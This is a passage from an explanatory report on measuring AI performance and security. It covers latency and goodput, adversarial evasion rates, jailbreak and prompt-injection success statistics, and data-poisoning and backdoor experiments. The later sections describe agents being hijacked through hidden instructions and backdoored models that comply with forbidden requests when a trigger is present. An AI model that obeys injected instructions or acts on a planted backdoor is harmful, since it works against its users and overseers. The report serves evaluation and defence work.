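| 95th percentile | 50 ms | 80 ms |
| 99th percentile | 1,000 ms | 80 ms |
| Deadline-miss rate | 2% | 0% |
| Mean tardiness | 18 ms | 0 ms |
| Longest tardiness | 900 ms | 0 ms |

The uneven detector misses the deadline for one image in 50, even though its mean, median and 95th-percentile latencies are all lower than the other detector's. At 30 images per second, it misses a deadline about every 1.7 seconds.

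The 99th percentile shows the problem here, but it would not if only five images in 1,000 were slow. Estimating high percentiles reliably also takes a lot of data. In a test of 1,000 requests, only ten are slower than the 99th percentile, so a few chance delays can change it considerably.

Tail latency matters more when one task depends on many requests. If a task has to wait for 20 independent requests, the chance that at least one is among the slowest 1%, and so delays the whole task, is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

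### Deadlines, slack and tardiness

Three measures in the comparison of detectors come from real-time systems, in which a result has to arrive by a deadline to be useful. The deadline-miss rate is the share of results that arrive late. Slack is the deadline minus the finishing time. Tardiness is how late a result is, and it is zero for a result that arrives on time:

tardiness = max(0, finishing time − deadline)

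The uneven detector has 50 milliseconds of slack on most images. On the slow ones, its slack is −900 milliseconds and its tardiness is 900 milliseconds.

Measuring slack can reveal a problem before any deadline is missed. The steady detector has 20 milliseconds of slack on every image. If a software update added 15 milliseconds to its processing time, the slack would fall to 5 milliseconds but the miss rate would stay at 0%. Another 10 milliseconds would then make every image late, and the miss rate would jump to 100%.

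A deadline-miss rate also doesn't show how the misses are spread over time. Twenty isolated misses in 1,000 images may do little harm, because the vehicle can use the previous image each time. Twenty in a row would leave it without a timely result for two-thirds of a second, during which a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels almost seven metres. Engineers therefore sometimes limit the number of misses in any run of consecutive results, for example to one in any ten.

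Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a late detection in a vehicle may be no better than none, as when a car perceives a pedestrian one second too late. They also warn that published speed results are often impossible to compare, because some researchers report milliseconds and others report energy, number of operations, images per second or even collisions.

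### Time to first token, throughput and goodput

Language models need further measures because their output arrives piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that runs industry benchmarks, divides the wait into two parts. Time to first token covers reading the input and producing the first piece of output. Time per output token is the average delay for each piece after that. For an answer of n tokens,

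total time = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token

With a first token after 2 seconds and 15 milliseconds for each later one, an answer of 1,250 tokens takes about 21 seconds.

Someone reading the answer as it appears cares most about how soon the first token arrives, provided the rest keeps up with their reading, but a program that needs the complete answer has to wait the full 21 seconds. A fast first token may also be useless, because many models write out their reasoning before the answer.

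Throughput is the amount of work a system completes per unit of time, usually measured in requests or tokens per second. It doesn't measure how long each user waits. Goodput takes waiting time into account by counting only useful requests, normally those that finish within a stated latency limit. A server that completes 100 requests per second, 60% of them on time, has a goodput of 60 requests per second. A server that completes only 80 per second, but 95% of them on time, has a higher goodput of 76.

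IntuitionLabs' *Measuring AI Serving Performance* (2026) recommends reporting goodput separately from throughput and latency, and Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) argues that buyers should compare goodput per dollar. The advice is sensible, but goodput depends on the chosen latency limit, so two companies' goodputs can be as hard to compare as their throughputs. The usual definition also counts a wrong answer as useful if it arrives on time. A stricter definition would count only answers that are both on time and correct.

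### Why latency needs a stated load

A server that answers in half a second when it has one user may take half a minute when it has a thousand. The reason is queueing. In the simplest mathematical model, a server handles one request at a time, and both the arrivals and the handling times are random. If handling takes s on average, and the server is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average time from arrival to answer is

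s / (1 − ρ)

The 99th percentile is about 4.6 times the average. With a handling time of 50 milliseconds, waiting times rise as follows:

| Share of time the server is busy | Average latency | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 seconds | 0.46 seconds |
| 90% | 0.5 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 99% | 5 seconds | 23 seconds |

Raising the load from 50% to 99% roughly doubles the number of requests served and multiplies the latency by 50. The hardware and the model are the same in every row, so a latency of "0.1 seconds" would be almost meaningless without the load.

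Real language-model servers work on many requests at once, so they do not follow this formula exactly, but the requests still share the same chips. *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an adopted standard, explains that the speed of each request depends on the length of its input and output and on how many other requests the server is handling.

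MLCommons built its newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, around this problem. Testers measure a system at many levels of load and plot the results as curves, because, in the words of MLCommons, "latency always explodes as utilization peaks". Nexithon Technologies quotes two points from results released in November 2026 for one class of NVIDIA system:

| Simultaneous requests | Total output | Output per user | Time to first token, 90th percentile |
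|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 tokens per second | 161 tokens per second | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 tokens per second | 32 tokens per second | 9.2 seconds |

At the heavier load, total output is about 61 times higher and the wait for the first token is about 47 times longer. A seller could truthfully advertise 49,000 tokens per second and a first token in 0.2 seconds, although the first figure comes from the heavier load and the second from the lighter one.

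A server's load depends on the length of each request as well as the number of users. NVIDIA (2026) notes that AI agents carry a conversation history that grows with every turn, so later requests in a task contain more text for the model to process. Ten agents near the end of long tasks can therefore put more load on a server than ten people asking short questions.

Testers also need to state where they start and stop timing. A request to a commercial model may pass through a gateway and a security filter before it reaches the model, and the answer may pass through both on the way back. Timing the model alone would then understate the delay that users experience. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), another draft, would require benchmarks to declare which of these layers they include.

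### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference, also run by MLCommons, is the main industry benchmark for how fast hardware and software run trained models. MLCommons published the latest round, version 6.1, in mid-September 2026 (HardverFokusz.hu, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). Companies test their own systems, but shared rules fix the program that generates the requests, the dataset and the quality target (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). In the Closed division, everyone must also use the same model. The hardware differs between entries so that buyers can compare it, and every company must disclose its processors, accelerator chips and software.

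MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, an older summary of the rules, describes several patterns in which the standard program can send requests. In the offline pattern, the program sends all the requests at the start and measures only throughput, with no limit on latency. In the server pattern, requests arrive at random times, as they would from independent users. The score is the highest arrival rate at which the system still meets a latency limit at the 99th percentile. This score is close to a goodput and much harder to inflate than a plain throughput figure. The rules required at least 270,336 requests in a server test, enough to put about 2,700 requests above the 99th percentile.

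Other patterns send the next request only when the previous one has finished. They suit a device with a single user, but they can hide delays. If the system freezes for ten seconds, the benchmark program stops sending requests and records one slow result. With independent users, requests would have kept arriving during the freeze, and all would have had to wait.

The latency limits vary by model and pattern. For large language models, MLCommons now also has an interactive pattern with tighter limits than the server one. The table gives 2026 limits for two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The GPT-OSS limits come from MLCommons (2026), and the DeepSeek server limits come from NVIDIA. The DeepSeek interactive limits are calculated from NVIDIA's description of them as 1.3 times shorter for the first token and five times faster for later ones.

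| Model | Pattern | Time to first token | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2.0 seconds | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | about 1.5 seconds | about 16 ms |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Server | 3.0 seconds | 80 ms |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Interactive | 2.0 seconds | 15 ms |

The average answer in the GPT-OSS speed test is 1,250 tokens long. A system at the limits would take about 103 seconds to finish such an answer in the server pattern and about 21 seconds in the interactive one. Even at the server limit, it would produce 12.5 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, but 103 seconds is a long wait for a program that needs the whole answer before it can continue. The September round also tested agents on multi-turn tasks, using small computers of the kind found in devices and robots, according to *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf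 v6.1* (Daws, 2026).

The accuracy floor stops companies from gaining speed by making the model much worse. For DeepSeek-R1, a system has to reach 99% of the model's accuracy with 16-bit numbers, which means getting 81.9% of answers exactly right. Companies can still store the numbers less precisely to make the model faster, as long as the system still meets the accuracy floor.

However, the floor applies only to the average. The DeepSeek test has 4,388 questions, so a faster version could get about 36 more wrong than the 16-bit version and still qualify, and those extra errors could all be in the same subject. Meeting the floor therefore doesn't show that the faster version is equally good for every group of users.

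Another gap in the GPT-OSS test is that it measures speed and accuracy on different tasks, so the results do not show how many answers are both correct and on time. The model summarises medical articles with little reasoning in the speed test, while the accuracy tasks include problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

Fixed rules also do not make all results comparable. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found the April 2026 results only partly comparable because the chipmakers had entered different models, patterns and system sizes. System size can reverse a ranking. On the DeepSeek server test, NVIDIA lists about 2.03 million tokens per second for a system with 288 chips and about 1.18 million for one with 72 newer chips. The larger system scored higher, but each newer chip produced more than twice as many tokens per second.

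MLPerf Inference is a fairly demanding test of robustness under heavy load, but it tests little else about robustness. Requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate, so the test does not include a sudden rush of users. It also uses clean data and does not measure how well the model performs on damaged or unfamiliar inputs.

### Trading accuracy against latency

Developers can often make a system more accurate by giving it more time. A model can reason for longer, examine an image at higher resolution or answer several times and take a vote. Randomized smoothing is an extreme case. The gain depends on the task. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images, so a system that mostly reads images could become much slower for a small improvement in accuracy.

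The exchange can also go wrong when there is a deadline. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time and misses its deadline 2% of the time. If lateness and errors are independent, its answer is both correct and on time in 0.90 × 0.98, or 88%, of cases. Running three copies with independent errors on separate chips and taking the majority answer raises accuracy to 97.2%. But if the system waits for all three copies, one late copy is enough to make it late, so it misses its deadline about 6% of the time. Its answer is then correct and on time in 0.972 × 0.94, or about 91%, of cases, so the vote is still worthwhile.

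On a busy day, each copy might miss the deadline 10% of the time. A single copy would then be correct and on time in 81% of cases and the vote in only 71%, so the load alone would make the more accurate design perform worse.

Assuming independence makes both designs look simpler than they are. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps less. Difficult inputs may also take longer to process, so the late answers may be the ones where the extra accuracy mattered most. To find out, testers have to record whether each answer was correct and how long it took, under a load like the one the system will face.

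## Attack experiments at run time: evasion rate

In an attack experiment, testers alter inputs within a stated attack budget. They usually report the evasion rate or robust accuracy. The evasion rate, also called the attack success rate, is the share of attacks that work. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the system still gets right under attack.

### The choice of denominator

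Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right before an attack and 630 right during it, and that the attack doesn't accidentally correct any of the 100 original mistakes. Testers can get four different figures from this one result:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 630 / 1,000 | 63% |
| Error rate under attack | 370 / 1,000 | 37% |
| Drop in accuracy | 90% − 63% | 27 points |
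| Evasion rate among originally correct inputs | 270 / 900 | 30% |

The 37% includes 100 mistakes the classifier made without any attacker. The 27-point figure includes those same 100 inputs as if they had withstood the attack. The 30% avoids both problems, so it best describes the attack's effect, although robust accuracy is a better measure of what users get.

Like other measures based only on the drop in accuracy, the evasion rate can make a worse classifier look better. A classifier that gets 700 of 1,000 inputs right before the attack and 560 during it has an evasion rate of only 20%, but its accuracy under attack is 56%, compared with 63% for the better classifier.

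On the reversed "evasion robustness" scale from the study of Android malware detectors, a classifier with a 30% evasion rate would score 70%, the same as its adversarial accuracy.

The count also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign fails if the classifier labels it a tree. If only 90 of the 270 new errors are the intended ones, the evasion rate for that attacker is 10%. In malware detection, attackers disguise only malicious files, so the denominator should include only those. Adding unattacked harmless files would raise robust accuracy without making the detector safer.

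### Budgets, minimum changes and curves

All these figures also depend on the attack budget, so HEART Library recommends measuring performance over a range of budgets, which gives a curve instead of a single score.

One way to draw the curve is to find the smallest change to each input that makes the classifier wrong. Suppose an attack on five correctly classified images succeeds with changes of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 20 brightness levels out of 255.

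| Largest permitted change (levels) | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 3 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 40% |
| 16 | 1 | 20% |
| 32 | 0 | 0% |

The median of the smallest changes is 5 levels and the mean is 7.6. The median is usually the safer summary, because a few very robust images can raise the mean even when most images are easy to attack. Both may be too high, since a better attack might find smaller changes.

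A curve can show that one classifier is better against small changes and another against large ones, a difference that a score at a single budget can't show. It also helps check the attack. With a budget of 128 levels, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy stays well above guessing at that budget, the attack isn't working properly.

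Attacks on CIFAR-10 images can usually change each colour value by up to 8 levels. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this limit is unrealistically high. At that limit, simple detection programs spotted nearly all the images altered by a standard set of attacks, so such attacks would rarely succeed against a system with a detector. The attacks also became less effective as image resolution increased, so results on tiny images may be a poor guide to results on larger ones.

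The point about detectors is weaker if the attacker knows that one is there, because the attacker can then search for changes that fool both the detector and the classifier. But the eight-level limit is a convention for comparing classifiers, not an estimate of what a real attacker would do, since someone who can put a sticker on a road sign has no reason to stay within it.

Attackers can also choose the kind of change. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which combines a review of the field with a testing toolkit, describes an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 16 models and nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. When they scored the models against the worst attack, accuracy was lower than random guessing would achieve. This is possible because an attacker steers the model away from the right answer.

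Averaging accuracy over attacks hides how often an attacker can succeed by trying more than one. If a model keeps 60% accuracy against each of two attacks, each attack fools it on 40% of inputs. If those inputs never overlap, the model's accuracy is only 20% against an attacker who can try both. Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness in leading CIFAR-10 models.

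### How adaptive attacks overturned high scores

A low evasion rate can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack was poor. White-box attacks on image classifiers usually rely on the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's scores. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the classifier, an effect called gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value, most tiny changes have no effect on the scores, so the attacker can't use the gradient to choose which pixels to change. The attack fails and measured robust accuracy rises, but the classifier may be nearly as easy to fool as before.

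An adaptive attacker knows about the rounding and accounts for it. Talluri traces a series of defences that failed against such attackers. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to make networks hard to attack. Athalye and colleagues then identified masked gradients as the common weakness of seven defences from a single 2018 conference, and overcame them wholly or in part. Other researchers later bypassed the 13 defences in one project.

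A recent case is diffusion purification, in which an image-generating model tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier tests had computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled too little of the method's randomness. After they corrected both errors, the measured robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Certified methods that also remove noise avoid this problem.

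Gradient masking can also happen by accident, so developers can unintentionally report a score that is too high. Li and colleagues found such masking in TRADES, a widely used method of robust training, under certain training settings.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and expertise, and a defence's inventors have little incentive to do it well. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) offers a strong standard test instead. It runs four attacks that need no tuning, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. Three use gradients in different ways. The fourth repeatedly changes the input and uses only the model's output scores, so it still works when the gradients are masked.

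Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, in all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard, which grew to more than 120 models. It tests every model with the same attacks under the same limits, so the scores are far easier to compare than those in separate papers. It covers two kinds of limit on an attacker's changes, as well as ordinary image corruptions.

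Developers can build defences that happen to resist AutoAttack's four fixed attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore accept outside results from adaptive attacks, especially for models where AutoAttack's output suggests its score is too high.

Even the leading model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack (75.3% accuracy). Talluri reports that a newer attack by Guo and colleagues outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so small differences near the top of a ranking mean little.

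AI agents may eventually make adaptive testing routine. Carlini and colleagues (2025) asked language-model agents to break defences without human help. The best agent solved 75% of competition-style exercises but broke only 13% of defences in real research code. Current models would probably do better.

### What counts as success against a language model

Testers of a language model first have to decide what counts as a successful attack, whereas with an image classifier they can usually tell whether an answer is wrong. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model produce content that its developer forbids. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user.

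A program can often check whether a hijacking succeeded, for example by checking whether the agent forwarded private messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a browser test that works this way. Definitions of success still vary. Dziemian's *Your AI agent can be compromised* (2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Of more than 272,000 attacks, at least one succeeded against each of the 13 models. Also counting hijackings that the user could see would give a higher success rate for the same attacks.

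Jailbreaks are harder to score, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing published success rates. The rates have to estimate comparable quantities, and each has to be a valid measurement of its quantity. They compare a violation of the first condition to a medical trial that measures survival after two years in one group and after three years in the other.

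An evasion rate can be invalid if the test requests aren't actually forbidden. Chu and colleagues tested models with 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules. Even with no attack, between 31% and 52% of the requests "succeeded", depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy.

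### Judge error

Someone or something also has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. This judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another language model. Suppose the attack truly succeeds in a share α of cases. If the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

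Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The difference vanishes once testers correct for those mistakes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
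| Real successes that the judge recognises (t) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected rate, (measured − f) / (t − f) | 50% | 50% |

The problem gets worse when successful attacks are rare, so a judge that is accurate enough to compare vulnerable models can be useless for comparing robust ones. If the true rate for both systems were 1%, the rates measured with the same judge would be about 17% for System A and 31% for System B, and nearly all the measured successes would be false alarms.

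Judges' error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that two of their judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another team's judge counted answers that contained only an end-of-text marker as successful attacks. The remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model and attack method and to publish the error rates separately, which few jailbreak studies do.

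### Repeated attempts

An attack with a small chance of success can become dangerous if repeated. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula used for pass@k. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test of that model, which dates from late 2025:

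| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This is probably because some of the attacker's goals were much easier to reach than others. Suppose the attacker always reaches 20 of 100 goals and never reaches the other 80. The success rate is then 20% however many times the attacker tries. If each goal instead has a 20% chance of success on every attempt, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the attacker reaches 89% of the goals at least once in ten tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they ran one model under different settings. The one-try rate stayed near 20% for most of them, but the rate over 49 tries rose considerably when the chance of success was spread across more requests.

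The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger when the attacker repeats the same methods against goals of varying difficulty. It can understate the danger when the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first.

Ignoring the number of tries can make one attack method look far better than another. In a study by Huang and colleagues, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, and a program selected the most promising answer, while the established method was judged on a single answer. If each independent try had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries would be 98%. The new method might still be better, but this comparison can't establish that.

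Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent forbidden requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, without any jailbreak method, and 83% succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the five-point difference is uncertain, but repetition could account for most of the apparent success of such methods.

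Counting attempts and counting goals can also give opposite impressions of the same experiment. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%, but attackers broke 100% of the systems at least once. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports both a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 chats for the competition.

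The relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker's situation. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can also send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes handled by AI agents. If the attack has a 0.1% chance of success against each agent and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is again 63%. If the agents all use the same model, their outcomes may be closely linked, and an email that works once may work in a large share of the inboxes.

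### Developers' figures in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. One set comes from a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The benchmark grew out of public competitions such as the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within the stated number of attempts.

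| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general safety filters but without its special protection against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that the other companies' models ran as publicly offered, with whatever safeguards that includes. The benchmark also leaves out attacks tailored to the newest models, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked across several older ones. Gaps this large probably reflect a real difference, but only for known attacks.

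Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". It therefore also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve with practice. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, first in an older version and then in a stronger one with longer training. These figures are for models that reason before answering, without the special protection:

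| Model | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but had the highest attack success rate against the stronger one. On the coding part of the fixed benchmark, Fable 5.1's attack success rate was only 0.3% after 15 attempts. Both versions of Shade had trained on the test scenarios, which real attackers can seldom do, so the 57% rate from this stress test is not a forecast of how often real attacks would succeed.

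Anthropic has a protection that scans the data an agent receives for hidden instructions. It cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 before. The protection would therefore do little against someone who gets 200 tries, although it would help a great deal against someone who gets only one.

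It is also unclear how far the Fable 5.1 figures describe Fable 5.1 itself. When a filter flags a request as possibly related to hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack was on an answer from the older model, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. That is encouraging, but the filter determined which attacks reached Fable 5.1, and those may have been easier to resist. The combined rate is the relevant one for a purchase because customers use the complete system.

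Even careful testers can misreport test conditions. Gray Swan discovered that some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards were labeled "without thinking" although the models had been reasoning. A changed default setting caused the error, and the September document corrects it.

Attack success rates also vary with the agent's task, which is why NIST advises testers to look at individual tasks as well as the total. VentureBeat reports that the rate against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 0% over 200 attempts in coding. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the rate was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Fable 5.1 did much better at computer use in Anthropic's September test, where the older type of attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%. The two successes were in different scenarios, so the rate by scenario was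 two in 14, or 14%.

Other developers' results also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers addressed the model directly, but higher ones when attacks came through tools and outside content. OpenAI published benchmark scores for the earlier GPT-5.2 without separate rates for each agent type or for repeated attempts, so buyers could not compare the scores with Anthropic's.

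An attack built for a specific system can succeed far more often than the attacks in a fixed test. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that a commissioned test of 720 attacks on an AI coding agent in 2026 found a success rate of 0.00%, while an attack that a security researcher had built for that agent worked in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs.

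## Attack experiments on training data: poisoning percentage

To study poisoning attacks, testers poison a training set themselves so that they know exactly how much of it is poisoned. They then train a model on it and measure the damage. They usually report the amount as a poisoning percentage, the share of the training data that is poisoned.

### Shares and counts

A percentage needs a denominator, and training data offers several.

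| Unit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 50 of 50,000 images, or 0.1% | The length of each sample, which matters for text |
| Number of samples | 50 images | The size of the dataset |
| Share of tokens | 420,000 of 260 billion, or 0.00016% | How many separate documents the tokens are in |
| Share of one class | 50 of 5,000 cat images, or 1% | Everything outside that class |
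| Share of participants | 5 of 100 hospitals, or 5% | How much data each participant has |

The 50 images in the first row could be the same 50 cat images as in the fourth. If the attacker wants the model to misread cats, 1% is more informative.

The last unit, the percentage of participants, is used for federated training, in which participants such as hospitals keep their data and send a central server only the model changes computed from it. An attacker who controls five small hospitals out of 100 might hold just 1% of the patient records. If the server weights every hospital equally, 5% is a better estimate of the attacker's influence than 1%. Even 5% may be too low, because a dishonest participant can send an exaggerated change.

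The number of poisoned documents can also be misleading. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the training data could make the page longer, which wouldn't change the count.

Sometimes neither the percentage nor the number of poisoned samples predicts an attack's success rate. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attack on a tweet-classification task that succeeded at least 99% of the time with 100 poisoned samples, or 1% of the training data. When the training data instead consisted of repeated or paraphrased questions from a smaller test set, the success rate stayed below 8% even with 2% of the data poisoned.

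### Clean accuracy and attack success

Some attackers poison training data to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. Others want to cause wrong answers on a few chosen inputs (a targeted attack) or on any input that contains a trigger (a backdoor). Testers need both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to distinguish these aims.

Suppose researchers test four malware detectors on a set of files, half of which are malicious. Attack success is the share of trigger-containing malicious files that a detector fails to flag.

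| Detector | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 97% | 3% |
| Poisoned to lower accuracy overall | 80% | 20% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 95% |
| Broken, so that it never flags anything | 50% | 100% |

Clean accuracy can't distinguish the backdoored detector from the unpoisoned one. The broken detector would seem to have the most effective backdoor if judged by attack success alone, although its owner would notice the fault at once. The second detector's 20% is its ordinary error rate, so it isn't evidence of a backdoor.

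Attack success rates also need to be compared with the compliance rate without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes backdoored models with 8 and 12 billion parameters that complied with 72% to 82% of forbidden requests when the trigger was present. The same models complied with 23% to 45% without it, so the trigger accounts for only part of their compliance.

For language models, testers often measure overall damage with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines the damage at a poison rate ε as

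Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

where both perplexities come from clean test text and the two models match in everything but the poison. If perplexity rises from 10 to 11, the damage is 10%.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots damage against the amount of poison. Its shape depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), four models gave bad medical advice steadily more often as the poisoned share of their fine-tuning data rose. (Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset.) *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a sudden jump at about 50 poisoned examples. *RAGLeak* (2026) reports that the attacker made most of its gains by the time the poisoned share reached 20% to 40%, and that larger shares mainly made the model less useful for ordinary tasks.

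Each point on the curve needs several training runs, because chance affects what a model learns. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model three times with 0.1% of its data poisoned. Attack success averaged 52% but ranged from 24% to 84%, so a tester who trained only one model could have reported either extreme.

The curve shows the dose at which damage crosses a stated limit. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model rated a statement favouring the first company as more probable than the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over an unpoisoned model,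 in percentage points. The last two columns give the dose at which the increase reaches 10 points, estimated from those figures.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% | Share at the limit | Poisoned tokens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 0.011% | 300,000 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.003% | 180,000 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 0.003% | 270,000 |
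| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | below 0.001% | below 280,000 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | below 0.001% | below 520,000 |

For the 150-million-parameter model, the limit of 10 lies 47% of the way from 4.7 to 16.0. Each tested dose is ten times the previous one, so a rough estimate of the dose that reaches the limit is 0.001% × 10^0.47, or about 0.003%. If repeated runs moved the curve up or down by three points, that dose could be anywhere from 0.0016% to 0.0054%, and a cautious owner would use the lower figure.

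The poisoned share of the training data at the limit is more than ten times smaller for the two largest models than for the smallest, because the larger models trained on more text. The number of poisoned tokens at the limit varies much less.

The answer also depends on when testers measure. After Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, no model in the table was more than 7.4 points above its unpoisoned counterpart, so none crossed the limit at any tested dose.

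### The 250-document experiment

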